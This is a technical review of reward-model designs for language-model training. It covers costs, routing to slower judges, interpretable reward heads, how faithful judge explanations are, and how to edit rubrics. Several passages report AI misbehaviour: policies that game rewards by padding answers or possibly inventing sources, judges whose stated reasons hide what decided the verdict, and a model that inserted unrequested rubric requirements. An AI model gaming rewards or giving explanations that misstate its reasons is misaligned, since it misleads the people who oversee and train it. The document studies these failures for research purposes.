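A scalar reward model costs more before training starts and less for each answer. Suppose a developer is choosing between an 8B scalar model and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a prompted judge, under these assumptions:

- A human preference label costs $0.40, the middle of the range that the Skywork team paid.
- The scalar model needs 10,000 labelled pairs for training. Both designs need another 500 for testing, to check the trained model or the judge's prompt.
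- Training takes 100 GPU-hours at $2 each, which is generous for so few pairs.
- The scalar model costs $0.10 to score 1,000 answers.
- The judge reads 1,500 tokens per answer and writes 1,000. At the prices Lail and Markham list, $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, 1,000 answers cost $6.50.

The scalar model then costs $4,400 before it scores anything, and the judge costs $200. The two designs cost the same after $N$ answers:

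$$N=\frac{4{,}400-200}{0.0065-0.0001}\approx 656{,}000$$

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Judge's cost per 1,000 answers | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.50 | 656,000 answers |
| The judge writes 100 tokens | $2.00 | 2.2 million |
| The judge grades each answer eight times | $41.50 | 101,000 |
| The scalar model needs 100,000 pairs | $6.50 | 6.3 million |
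| Experts label the pairs at $10 each | $6.50 | 15.7 million |

Eight grades cost less than eight times as much because the developer pays for the input only once.

In two papers, the actual cost of a prompted judge was lower than $6.50 per 1,000 answers. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on a Gemini judge over 50 training steps. With 32 prompts per step and eight answers to each, that is about $0.94 per 1,000 answers. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 128,000 calls to a judge cost about $500, or $3.90 per 1,000 calls.

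Those two runs were far too small for cost alone to justify training a reward model. Liu and colleagues' run was large enough under the basic assumptions. It scored 1.2 million answers if their batch size of 1,024 counts answers, and 9.8 million if it counts prompts. A developer should add up the answers from every run that will use the same reward function, since the developer pays for the labels once and needs new ones only if the desired behaviour changes.

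In this example, labels account for $4,000 of the $4,200 difference and computing for the other $200. An adapter that eliminated the computing cost would save less than 5% of the scalar model's initial cost. It would save much more if it also needed fewer labels, but developers would have to show that separately for each task. An adapter judge that writes long rationales may combine the disadvantages of both designs, because the developer pays for preference labels and then for slow scoring.

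### Sending only the hard cases to a slow judge

Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow Thinking RM is designed to avoid unnecessary reasoning. A single model first computes the probabilities that its next token will be "A" or "B", the labels of the two answers it is comparing. Software treats the choice as uncertain if those probabilities are close and other tokens together have a high probability. It then adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the model reason before choosing the better answer. The model can reuse its computation for the rest of the prompt.

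Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.55 and "B" 0.40. The gap of 0.15 is below the 8B model's threshold of 0.642, so the model will reason if the second sign is also present. Each threshold is the average for the training cases that the model had judged correctly.

| Benchmark | Fast only | Slow only | Both | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% | 44.0% |
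| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% | 27.1% |

The combined method's savings are relative to reasoning on every case. Across all the benchmarks, it stopped at the fast verdict in 38.9% of the 14,632 cases. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those verdicts.

A simpler rule based only on the gap between "A" and "B" saved 41% of tokens on average and scored 84.1. For many developers that would be the better choice, since it nearly doubles the saving and lowers the score by only about 0.2 points.

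The method saves little on JudgeBench because the model is unsure about most of the benchmark's questions. The savings may also be small in policy training, since answers from the same policy are often hard to tell apart. The judge also compares answers in pairs, so the number of comparisons still grows with the square of the group size.

Xu and colleagues use a trained reward model to compare two answers and estimate how unfamiliar the pair is. They send only unfamiliar pairs to a separate, slower judge, DeepSeek-R1. For the same number of calls to R1, this gave more accurate preferences and better policies than choosing pairs at random. R1 is worth calling because it can be much more accurate on difficult pairs. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, it was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for an earlier 8B Skywork reward model.

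The type of question can also guide whether to use a judge that reasons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared the same Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code, but it helped little and sometimes hurt on safety and knowledge. The researchers also trained a router to stay within a budget even if the mix of questions changes. During training, they gave extra weight to the most expensive cases and the ones the router handled worst.

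Escalating to a larger model isn't always worthwhile. Lail and Markham tried sending answers to GPT-5.4 when the smaller GPT-5.4 mini graded them inconsistently, but inconsistency was only weakly related to error. Averaging eight grades from the small model, with a one-sentence criterion, matched averaging eight from GPT-5.4 at about a quarter of the cost.

A small set of human labels can show whether another judge is worth paying for. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) describes a method that adds a judge only if it improves predictions of the human labels over those from the judges already chosen. On one test of instruction following, the method used about 3.5 of seven judges per case and was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a simple panel of all seven. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, it stopped after one judge.

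## What each design shows of its reasons

Writing out reasons makes a judge much slower, and those reasons often don't explain the score. Judges regularly reach the right verdict with a flawed critique, and their verdicts can depend on something missing from their explanations. Scalar reward models write no explanation, but researchers have rebuilt the last step of some of them from parts that a person can label.

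### A readable standard, explanation or computation

People who call a reward function interpretable may mean any of three things:

- Its standard is readable if someone has written down the criteria, as in a rubric.
- Its explanation is readable if it produces a rationale for each verdict.
- Its computation is readable if a person can find out what inside the model produced the score.

A developer can read a judge's rubric and explanations but not the computation behind its choices. Suppose a rubric puts accuracy first, and the judge compares two answers about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, one labelled "2025" and the other "1950". The judge picks the first and writes that its advice is more accurate. When the developer swaps only the labels, the judge picks the other answer and again writes that its choice is more accurate. The developer would not learn from the rubric or either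 explanation that the date decided the outcome.

| Design | Standard | Explanation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head, with full training or an adapter | Implicit in the preference labels | None | Partly readable with a special head |
| Prompted judge | Written in the prompt | Written for each verdict | Hidden |
| Trained judge with a rubric | Partly in the rubric, partly in the weights | Written for each verdict | Hidden |

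An adapter may supply most of a trained judge's accuracy, so a developer who reads only the rubric may miss most of what the judge has learned.

### Scores built from parts that a person can label

An ordinary scalar head adds up about 4,000 numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues used as their true standard, first predicts 19 ratings with names such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, combine them as follows:

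$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(a_k(x,y)-\lambda_k\,v(x,y)\big)$$

Here $a_k$ is the answer's rating on attribute $k$, and $v$ is its verbosity rating. The researchers set each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected rating no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset. If an answer has 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity, and $\lambda_k$ is 0.4, its corrected helpfulness is 0.6. A small network computes the weights $g_k$, which are never negative and sum to 1, from the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about poisons than in an algebra problem.

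ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the first RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. The backbone stayed frozen, so the whole gain came from new layers applied to the same hidden state. Those layers were trained on eight sets of ratings and ten sets of preferences, which may explain much of the improvement.

Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, give further evidence that a single score leaves out useful information. They point out that a reward model can give nearly equal scores to a good and a bad answer even when its hidden states clearly separate them. Moving each answer's reward towards the rewards of answers with similar hidden states improved the trained policies, but when they shuffled the hidden states among the answers, the policies did worse than with ordinary GRPO.

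A developer can see how much each attribute added to an ArmoRM score, but not what in the answer led to its helpfulness score of 0.8. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, which breaks the reward into much finer parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. With an 8B Llama backbone, the list has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. SARM places the autoencoder halfway up the backbone, discards the layers above it, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the active features.

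GPT-4o then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a label for it. One feature, labelled as derogatory and offensive, has a negative weight, so it lowers the score. But the labels can mislead. Another feature is labelled "Ethical considerations", but one of its three example texts is a stock offer to answer further questions. A developer who trusted that label might not realise that the model was also rewarding such offers.

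*SAFER* (2025) uses the same kind of autoencoder to look for safety features in an existing reward model. This requires no new reward model, but the score still comes from the original head, not directly from the labelled features.

The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM), from Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, adds up factors that can never be negative:

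$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k}\theta_k(x,y)\,\phi_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the strength of factor $k$ in this answer, and $\phi_k$ is the factor's weight for all answers. The model estimates a probability distribution for each to represent uncertainty, and training pushes most of them towards zero. Since no factor can subtract from the score, two large factors cannot cancel each other out. A harmful answer can score low only by activating few valuable factors, whereas SARM can subtract points for the harm itself.

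BNRM's near-zero weights seem to remove some biases. Duan and colleagues trained 2B Gemma reward models with LoRA adapters and tested them on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answers are longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.123 for BNRM. GPT-5 wrote the labels for the most important factors, so those labels need the same caution as SARM's.

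| Model | Parts of the score | Benchmark | Accuracy | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 19 rated attributes | RewardBench | 89.0 | 83.6 (source of its backbone) |
| SARM 4B | Sparse features | RewardBench 2 | 73.6 | 71.8 (earlier Skywork 8B) |
| BNRM 8B | Non-negative factors | RewardBench | 93.6 | 93.1 (the Skywork 8B model it started from) |

A more readable head can be just as accurate, although the advantages in the last two rows are small. About 70% of SARM's lead came from Ties, the smallest domain, and its 2B and 3B versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2. BNRM had a round of training that its comparison model did not.

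### Large contributions are not always causes

All three heads make the last step readable, but most of the computation happens in the layers below. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tried to trace the scores of ArmoRM and the earlier 8B Skywork model through those layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the scalar head takes a weighted sum of the entries in the final total, so a developer can split the score exactly into one contribution per component.

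Nadaf then swapped components' outputs between the preferred and the rejected answer and measured how much the score changed. On one helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward layer of the Skywork model contributed 5.60 points, more than any other component, but swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the output of the first feed-forward layer changed the score by 30.31 points. The rank correlation between the components' contributions and the effects of swapping their outputs averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the components in the same order.

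One reason is that later layers depend on the early ones, while other paths can make up for a change near the end. Nadaf ran this test on only three pairs per model, so the exact correlations mean little. But the result suggests that even an exact breakdown of a score may not show what caused it.

### Explanations that resemble human ones

Agnihotri and Pandey support their claim of transparency with a test called HH-Rationales, which contains 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data with explanations written by people. GPT-4 rated how closely each judge's explanations resembled the human ones. Agnihotri and Pandey report scores of about 9 out of 10 for their adapter-trained judge and about 5 for judges with no training or examples.

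The result suggests that the trained judge's explanations mention the kinds of things people mention, which makes the explanations easier to follow. It is not evidence that those things produced the verdict. If a judge picked answer B for its length and the annotators had written about accuracy, a good paragraph about accuracy would get a high similarity rating, while "I chose B because it is longer" would get a low one despite being true.

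Researchers call an explanation plausible if it resembles what a person would write, and faithful if it describes what produced the output. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) treats these as separate properties. Training a model to imitate human explanations can be enough to make its own more plausible. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), fine-tuning made a model's explanations almost identical to human ones on a measure of similarity in meaning, with scores of 0.99 to 1.

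Comparing critiques with human explanations is still a good way to find wrong ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports a test on 49 critiques that people had checked for correctness. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% of them correctly when it judged them directly, and 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 27% and 73%. A critique that passes this check may still have had no influence on the verdict.

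### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges choose an answer for the same reasons as people. They used comparisons for which experts had explained their choices, and GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. The judge lists its reasons, usually five, in order of importance and then names the winner. Another model matches the two lists, and each of the judge's reasons can match at most one human reason. The paper's measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

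In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that B failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini chose B too but found none of them. It praised B's emoji and the claim in its heading to be under 100 characters, but didn't check the length of either answer.

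The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40% of the human reasons. The measure is strict, since some explanations contain seven reasons and a list of five can match at most 71% of the seven. A judge also gets no credit for a sound reason that the experts missed. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is hiding its real goals, but their results are evidence only that the judges take shortcuts.

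They also trained judges with one of two rewards. The first depended only on the verdict. The second multiplied the verdict's score, 1 or 0, by a score for matching the human reasons.

| Judge | Human reasons matched, general tasks | Human reasons matched, creative writing | Reasons that praise one answer without comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
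| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the explanations worse. Training on both verdicts and human-written reasons also made the judges more accurate, raising the 30B judge's average on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 80.3 to 84.6. A policy trained with that judge scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The disadvantage is that people have to write the reasons.

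*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* attributes the problem to comparisons having only two possible answers. A judge that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever critique came with the lucky guess. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where there are many possible answers and bad working rarely leads to the right one. The paper reports flawed critiques for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from the 7B version of RM-R1. In EnGRICH, Li and colleagues also reward the judge's critiques, using a LoRA adapter as the verifier.

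Both measures compare a judge's reasons with people's, so neither directly tests what caused the verdict. Wang and colleagues came closer in a failed experiment where they rewarded only the reasons, and the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. Writing the reasons first therefore does not guarantee that the verdict follows from them.

A judge's rationale can also contain information that its score leaves out. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) trained a simple regression to predict human ratings from a judge's score and an embedding of its rationale (a list of numbers representing the text). The predictions were better than the judge's own scores, though part of the gain may come from learning how the human raters used the scale. If a developer uses such a prediction as the reward, the rationale does affect the reward, but through an embedding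 that people can't read.

### Influences that the judge does not mention

A more direct test of faithfulness changes an irrelevant detail and checks whether the judge's explanation cites it as a reason. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with the date labels from the rice example. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts, and showed each pair once with the labels one way and once with them swapped. The shift in the table is how much more often, in percentage points, the judge chose an answer when it was labelled 2025 instead of 1950. The other columns give the share of explanations that mentioned the date.

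| Judge | Shift, factual | Mentioned | Shift, creative | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift, 71 points on the creative texts, and never mentioned the date. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study that used the same two measures, also found that the judges' explanations left out the labels that had changed their verdicts.

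A date can be a fair reason to prefer one factual answer, since advice from 1950 may be outdated. That would justify the shift but not the failure to mention the date, and it is a much weaker reason in creative writing. The judges were also older models and had to give the verdict before the reason, so these results are weaker evidence about judges that reason first. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, to make judges less sensitive to such cues.

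### What separate criterion scores add

When a judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, a developer can check each verdict against the answer, which is much easier than deciding whether a 7 out of 10 was right. They can also track the pass rate for each criterion during training and notice changes that might hardly move an overall average. For example, if nearly every answer suddenly passes "cites a source", they can check whether the policy has started to invent sources.

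For *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the researchers marked 664 rubric items for 100 answers from different stages of a training run, and compared their marks with those of the judge, gpt-oss-20b. The judge and the researchers agreed on 89.3% of the items. Each answer had 6.6 items on average, so if disagreements were independent, they would agree on every item for only about 47% of answers. The judge also named the reasoning step that each item concerned. When the judge and the researchers both named a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time.

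The marks and written reasons still don't show what produced each verdict. When a judge marks all the criteria in one pass, its overall assessment of the answer might determine the individual marks. A developer can test for this by changing the answer. If the written reason for deducting a point is that advice about a sourdough starter didn't mention mould, the developer can add a sentence about mould and score the answer again. The mark for safety warnings should rise and the mark for clarity should stay about the same. If both rise, or neither does, the written reason was not a reliable account of the score.

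## How each design is changed when the wanted behaviour changes

Editing a judge's rubric takes minutes, while collecting new preferences and retraining a reward model can take weeks. But the case for a small judge also depends on the edit changing the reward as intended, which it often doesn't. Some edits barely affect the verdicts, and others change far more than intended.

### Making the reward stop favouring long answers

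Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. One answer says six minutes, then cold water. Another gives the same advice in four paragraphs that include a history of the egg timer. The reward function scores the longer answer higher, so the policy has started padding all its answers. The developer wants to stop rewarding padding but still allow long answers to questions that need them, such as how to contest a parking fine.

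With a full reward model, the developer changes the preference data and retrains all the weights. To reduce a preference for long answers, for example, they can collect new pairs in which a short answer beats a padded one, or reweight the pairs they have. If the longer answer won 60,000 of 100,000 pairs, giving each of those pairs a weight of two thirds makes their total weight equal to that of the other 40,000. This also reduces the influence of pairs in which the longer answer won because it was better.

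Retraining may remove only part of the length bias. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model had a correlation of 0.533 with answer length, and the paper's corrected training lowered it only to 0.468. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that a different correction during training worked better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that attempts to remove length bias can also make a model prefer short wrong answers to correct ones, and that several newer reward models penalise long answers.

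With an adapter, the developer needs the same kind of pairs but perhaps not many, since the HARVE adapters were trained on fewer than 1,000. The developer can also keep one adapter for concise answers and another for detailed ones, and switch between them. If a new adapter works badly, they can put the old one back.

With a prompted judge, the developer might replace "Reward thorough, detailed answers" with "Give no credit for extra length unless the person can use what it adds". The new sentence applies to the next answer the judge scores.

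| Design | What the developer changes | What to check afterwards | What else may shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward model | Preference pairs, then all the weights | Accuracy on every kind of question, and the size of the gaps between scores | Any other learned preference, and the best KL coefficient |
| Adapter | Preference pairs, then the adapter, or which adapter is in use | The same, especially on questions the new pairs don't cover | Skills such as mathematics, if the new dataset is small |
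| Prompted judge | A sentence | Whether the verdicts changed at all, on every model that uses the prompt | Verdicts on other criteria, and the number of ties |

The same test pairs can work for all three designs. *Judging the Judges*, the April 2026 study that padded answers, also includes pairs in which the longer answer is more complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash always chose the complete answer, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 88% of the time, although all three models also favoured padding. After the edit, a judge should no longer favour the padded answers but should still choose the complete ones.

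*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds a check on ordinary preference data by measuring accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. If the two accuracies were 85% and 55% before the change, 74% and 72% afterwards would be a clear improvement, but 55% and 85% would mean the developer had only reversed the bias.

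When the wanted length changes, the most predictable fix may be to leave the reward function unchanged and have a program count the words. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to zero whenever an answer exceeds the limit for its task. It also uses code to check every criterion that code can check, which leaves fewer grading mistakes for the policy to exploit. A word limit can't distinguish useful detail from padding, though, so the developer still needs a judge for answers within the limit.

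### How closely judges follow the rubric

Zhang (2026), in *Share the Judge, Learn the Deferral*, measured how much a rubric affects a judge, using 99,952 examples that each came with a rubric. The right rubric added 2.11 points over no rubric, and an unrelated one subtracted 2.66. Replacing an unrelated rubric with the right one therefore added less than 5 points.

The right rubric may add little because a judge without one already applies much the same standard. A judge that strictly followed a rubric about code style would have almost no basis for choosing between two answers about a parking fine. A judge that loses only 2.66 points when given an unrelated rubric must therefore be relying mostly on what it learned in training. That protects it from bad rubrics, but could also make it ignore a rubric edit that conflicts with its training. Averages can hide larger effects, however, because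 a sentence about length matters only when length and quality favour different answers.

A more direct test is to reverse a criterion and see whether the verdict changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this for answers to 1,000 medical conversations. Their judge, Qwen2.5 7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2% for answers by Llama. Even a perfect judge might not always change its verdict, because an answer that mentions no dose fails both "names the correct dose" and "names a wrong dose". But the judge also did poorly when the answer changed instead of the criterion. Given one answer written to meet a criterion and another written to violate it, its verdicts differed as they should in only 37.7% of pairs.

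Stronger judges can follow a rubric much more closely. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), Claude models graded security reports against lists of yes-or-no checks, and a report had to pass every check. The share of correct reports that passed ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on the checks. Switching between Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus usually changed that share by only a few percentage points. The strictest lists included checks for things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problems.

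The two results are compatible. Asgari and colleagues used newer models, and a judge's preferences have little effect on its answer to a specific question about whether a report contains certain advice. Requiring a report to pass every check also magnifies small changes. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass. Yue and colleagues found that longer guidance can matter too, using guides for whole domains.

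A rubric may still add little to the trained policy. *Judging the Judges*, the October 2026 study of rubric rewards, also trained policies with judges that compared two answers without a rubric. With GPT-4o-mini, the policy scored 0.312 on medical conversations this way, and 0.296 when the judge graded single answers against a rubric. With DeepSeek, the scores were 0.306 without a rubric and 0.317 with one. The two setups differed in both the rubric and the way of judging, so a benefit from comparing answers could have hidden a benefit from the rubric.

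Editing one criterion in a judge's prompt can also affect its verdicts on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares verdicts when criteria are judged one at a time and when they are judged together. Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but every verdict matched for only 36% of answers. Adding a line about length could therefore change the mark for accuracy. Judging each criterion in a separate call avoids this but costs more.

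### One adapter for each standard

Swapping adapters may be a firmer way to change the standard, because each adapter can learn one criterion from examples, but adapters seem to work better when they start from a judge trained on all the criteria. Zhang trained eight adapters, each on a different group of criteria, and they scored 10.05 points lower than one judge trained on all of them. If the eight divided the data among them, each had about 12,500 examples on average, and none could learn from the others' examples. Starting each adapter from the shared judge recovered most of the loss. A developer who wants a concise-answers adapter would therefore probably do better to train a general judge first and then specialise it.

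Separate adapters can work well when the criteria are narrow and have good data. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a separate LoRA adapter for each of six yes-or-no criteria on Qwen3 8B. The adapters averaged 90.4 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best large commercial judge averaged 78.6. The published comparison doesn't include a single adapter trained on all six criteria, so it doesn't contradict Zhang's result.

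Zhang also combined judges of three sizes in a cascade, where a smaller judge can pass a case to a larger one. The cascade scored 89.40% on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.75% for the largest judge alone, and used 41.5% as much compute. A cascade can beat its largest judge only if the smaller ones are right on some cases that the largest gets wrong. Using a cascade also makes edits harder to test, because a new sentence has to work on all three judges.

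### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

A developer can make sure that a written rule counts by giving it an explicit weight in the reward. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an early version from OpenAI. A prompted language model answers yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it refuses or criticises the user. The method adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

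$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. Most of the features $\phi_i$ are the probabilities that the answers to the questions are "yes", and the rest combine these into categories such as "ideal". The weights $w_i$ come from training on pairs of answers that the rules have already ranked, with this loss:

$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{worse}})-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

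Suppose the reward model gives 1.8 to a polite refusal and 2.0 to a judgmental one, although under the rules the polite one should score higher. The grader assigns the polite refusal a 0.1 probability of being judgmental and the judgmental one a 0.9 probability. With a weight of −1.5 on that feature, the totals become 1.65 and 0.65. The polite refusal now scores 1 point higher, and the loss is zero.

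Each type of response has only about 20 features, so fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Researchers labelled 518 answers to help them write the grader's prompts, and a language model generated the pairs for fitting the weights. In a human evaluation, the resulting policy avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of its answers and refused 3.0% of safe requests. A policy trained on human safety labels always avoided unsafe content but refused 15.3% of safe requests. The evaluators were on the research team but did not know which policy had written each answer.

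Changing a reward model through its data can be hard. In the first attempt at the human-label version, safety labels were only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the policy trained with it refused every safe request in the test set. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers discovered this after PPO and had to add refusals to the data by hand and train again.

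The developer could use this method against padding by adding the question "Does the answer contain material that the user has no use for?", checking the grader on labelled examples and refitting the weights. The grader has to be capable enough to answer accurately. Average accuracy on the safety questions was 93.6% for the largest model Mu and colleagues tried and 43.8% for the smallest. They also note that clear rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

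### Training a judge to follow stated principles

Rule-Based Rewards need new weights when the rules change. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (*RewardAnything*, 2025) instead trained an 8B judge to apply whatever principle is in its prompt. They wrote 200 principles, such as preferring clear, concise language without jargon, and kept 50 for testing. Four large language models ranked answers by how well the answers followed each principle, and the judge learned to reproduce rankings that most of the models agreed on. The table shows accuracy on the 50 new principles.

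| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 71.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |
| RewardAnything, the same backbone trained with principles | 81.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |
| FsfairX, a scalar reward model | 71.4 |

The training clearly helped the judge apply principles it had not seen before. But the scalar model matched the untrained Qwen3, so an ordinary sense of quality is enough to get many answers right. GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it helped create the rankings. The researchers kept only the rankings that two people had checked and accepted.

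Yu and colleagues also tried a principle that told the judge to put accuracy above style and length, much like the one in the long-answer example. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answers are longer, Qwen3 8B without further training scored 74.4% with this principle and RewardAnything scored 84.4%, so the same instruction can work much better after training. Good preference data can achieve as much without an instruction, since the Llama 8B model from Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.5%.

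Nvidia has since released a 32B generative reward model that follows principles. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists its score on the whole of RM-Bench as 86.2%, compared with 86.4% for RewardAnything. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim train safety judges on varied rubrics so that the judges don't just memorise one template. They cite tests in which stylistic changes alone made a difference of up to 24 percentage points in the share of unsafe answers that judges missed. A developer who edits a sentence should therefore also test a paraphrase of it, because different results would show that the judge is responding to the wording as well as the meaning.

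### Criteria missing from the rubric

A judge can't apply a criterion that is missing from its rubric, even if it follows the rubric perfectly. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a language model write criteria for reviewing the documents in company takeovers and similar deals. On four test tasks, its large pools of candidate criteria covered 87.6% of the criteria that senior experts had written. But the 60 candidates the system ranked highest covered only 34.9%, although a different 60 could have matched the full pool's coverage.

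The system ranked a criterion higher when it resembled many others in the pool. That favours common concerns and repetition over rare requirements, such as stating that a contract is worth $43.2 million. A language model decided which criteria matched the experts', without a human check, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists further faults in generated rubrics, including overlapping criteria and criteria that reward the wrong thing. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes some omissions to writing the rubric from a single general viewpoint, and has the model write criteria from several roles instead.

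Using more judges doesn't fill the gaps. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes a test that combined seven judges' scores on the same written criteria. On mathematics questions, this raised a measure of how well the scores predicted preferences from 0.722 to 0.726, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Weng and colleagues add an overall score to cover what the rubric leaves out. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, then rates it as a whole without seeing the rubric. Code checks any exact limits. If the rubric score is 0.9, the code score is 1.0 and the overall score is 0.6, equal weights give a reward of 0.83. With Qwen3.5 35B as the judge, the combination raised the RewardBench 2 score from 80.0 to 85.1.

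The overall score also makes the reward harder to edit. If the judge generally scores long answers higher, deleting "thorough" from the rubric does not remove that bias from the overall score. The developer has to choose how much weight to give this score, which may catch omissions but does not respond to changes in the rubric.

### Who can make the change, and what can go wrong

Changing a full reward model takes people who can collect preferences and run a large training job. Changing an adapter takes the same skills but less hardware. Anyone with access to the prompt can change a prompted judge, including a doctor or lawyer who has never trained a model. If the judge is a commercial service, its provider can also change the reward by updating the model. With Rule-Based Rewards, policy staff can write the rules while engineers test the grader and fit the weights.

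Wider access lets people with the relevant expertise correct the reward themselves. But it also removes the delay in which someone might have noticed a mistake, and a language model can now make the edits too. Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to review rubrics for ambiguity and gaps. In one case, the model added requirements that were not in the task, and the pass rate for correct reports fell from 97% to 6%. In another, it deleted a check for omitted risks as "vague", although the check had come from human labels. The rubric then caught only 8% to 25% of unexpected omissions, down from 100%. In the long-answer example, a similar review might add "gives background" and "includes examples", which would bring the padding back.

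Ordinary accuracy can hide such damage. One of Asgari and colleagues' rubrics passed only 5.6% of correct reports, but it would have been 89% accurate on a test set in which nine out of ten reports were flawed. They therefore recommend reporting separately how many good answers pass and how many bad ones fail. They also cite an experiment by Ding and others in which edits passed standard validation but shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%, and the shift carried over into models trained on the judge's verdicts.

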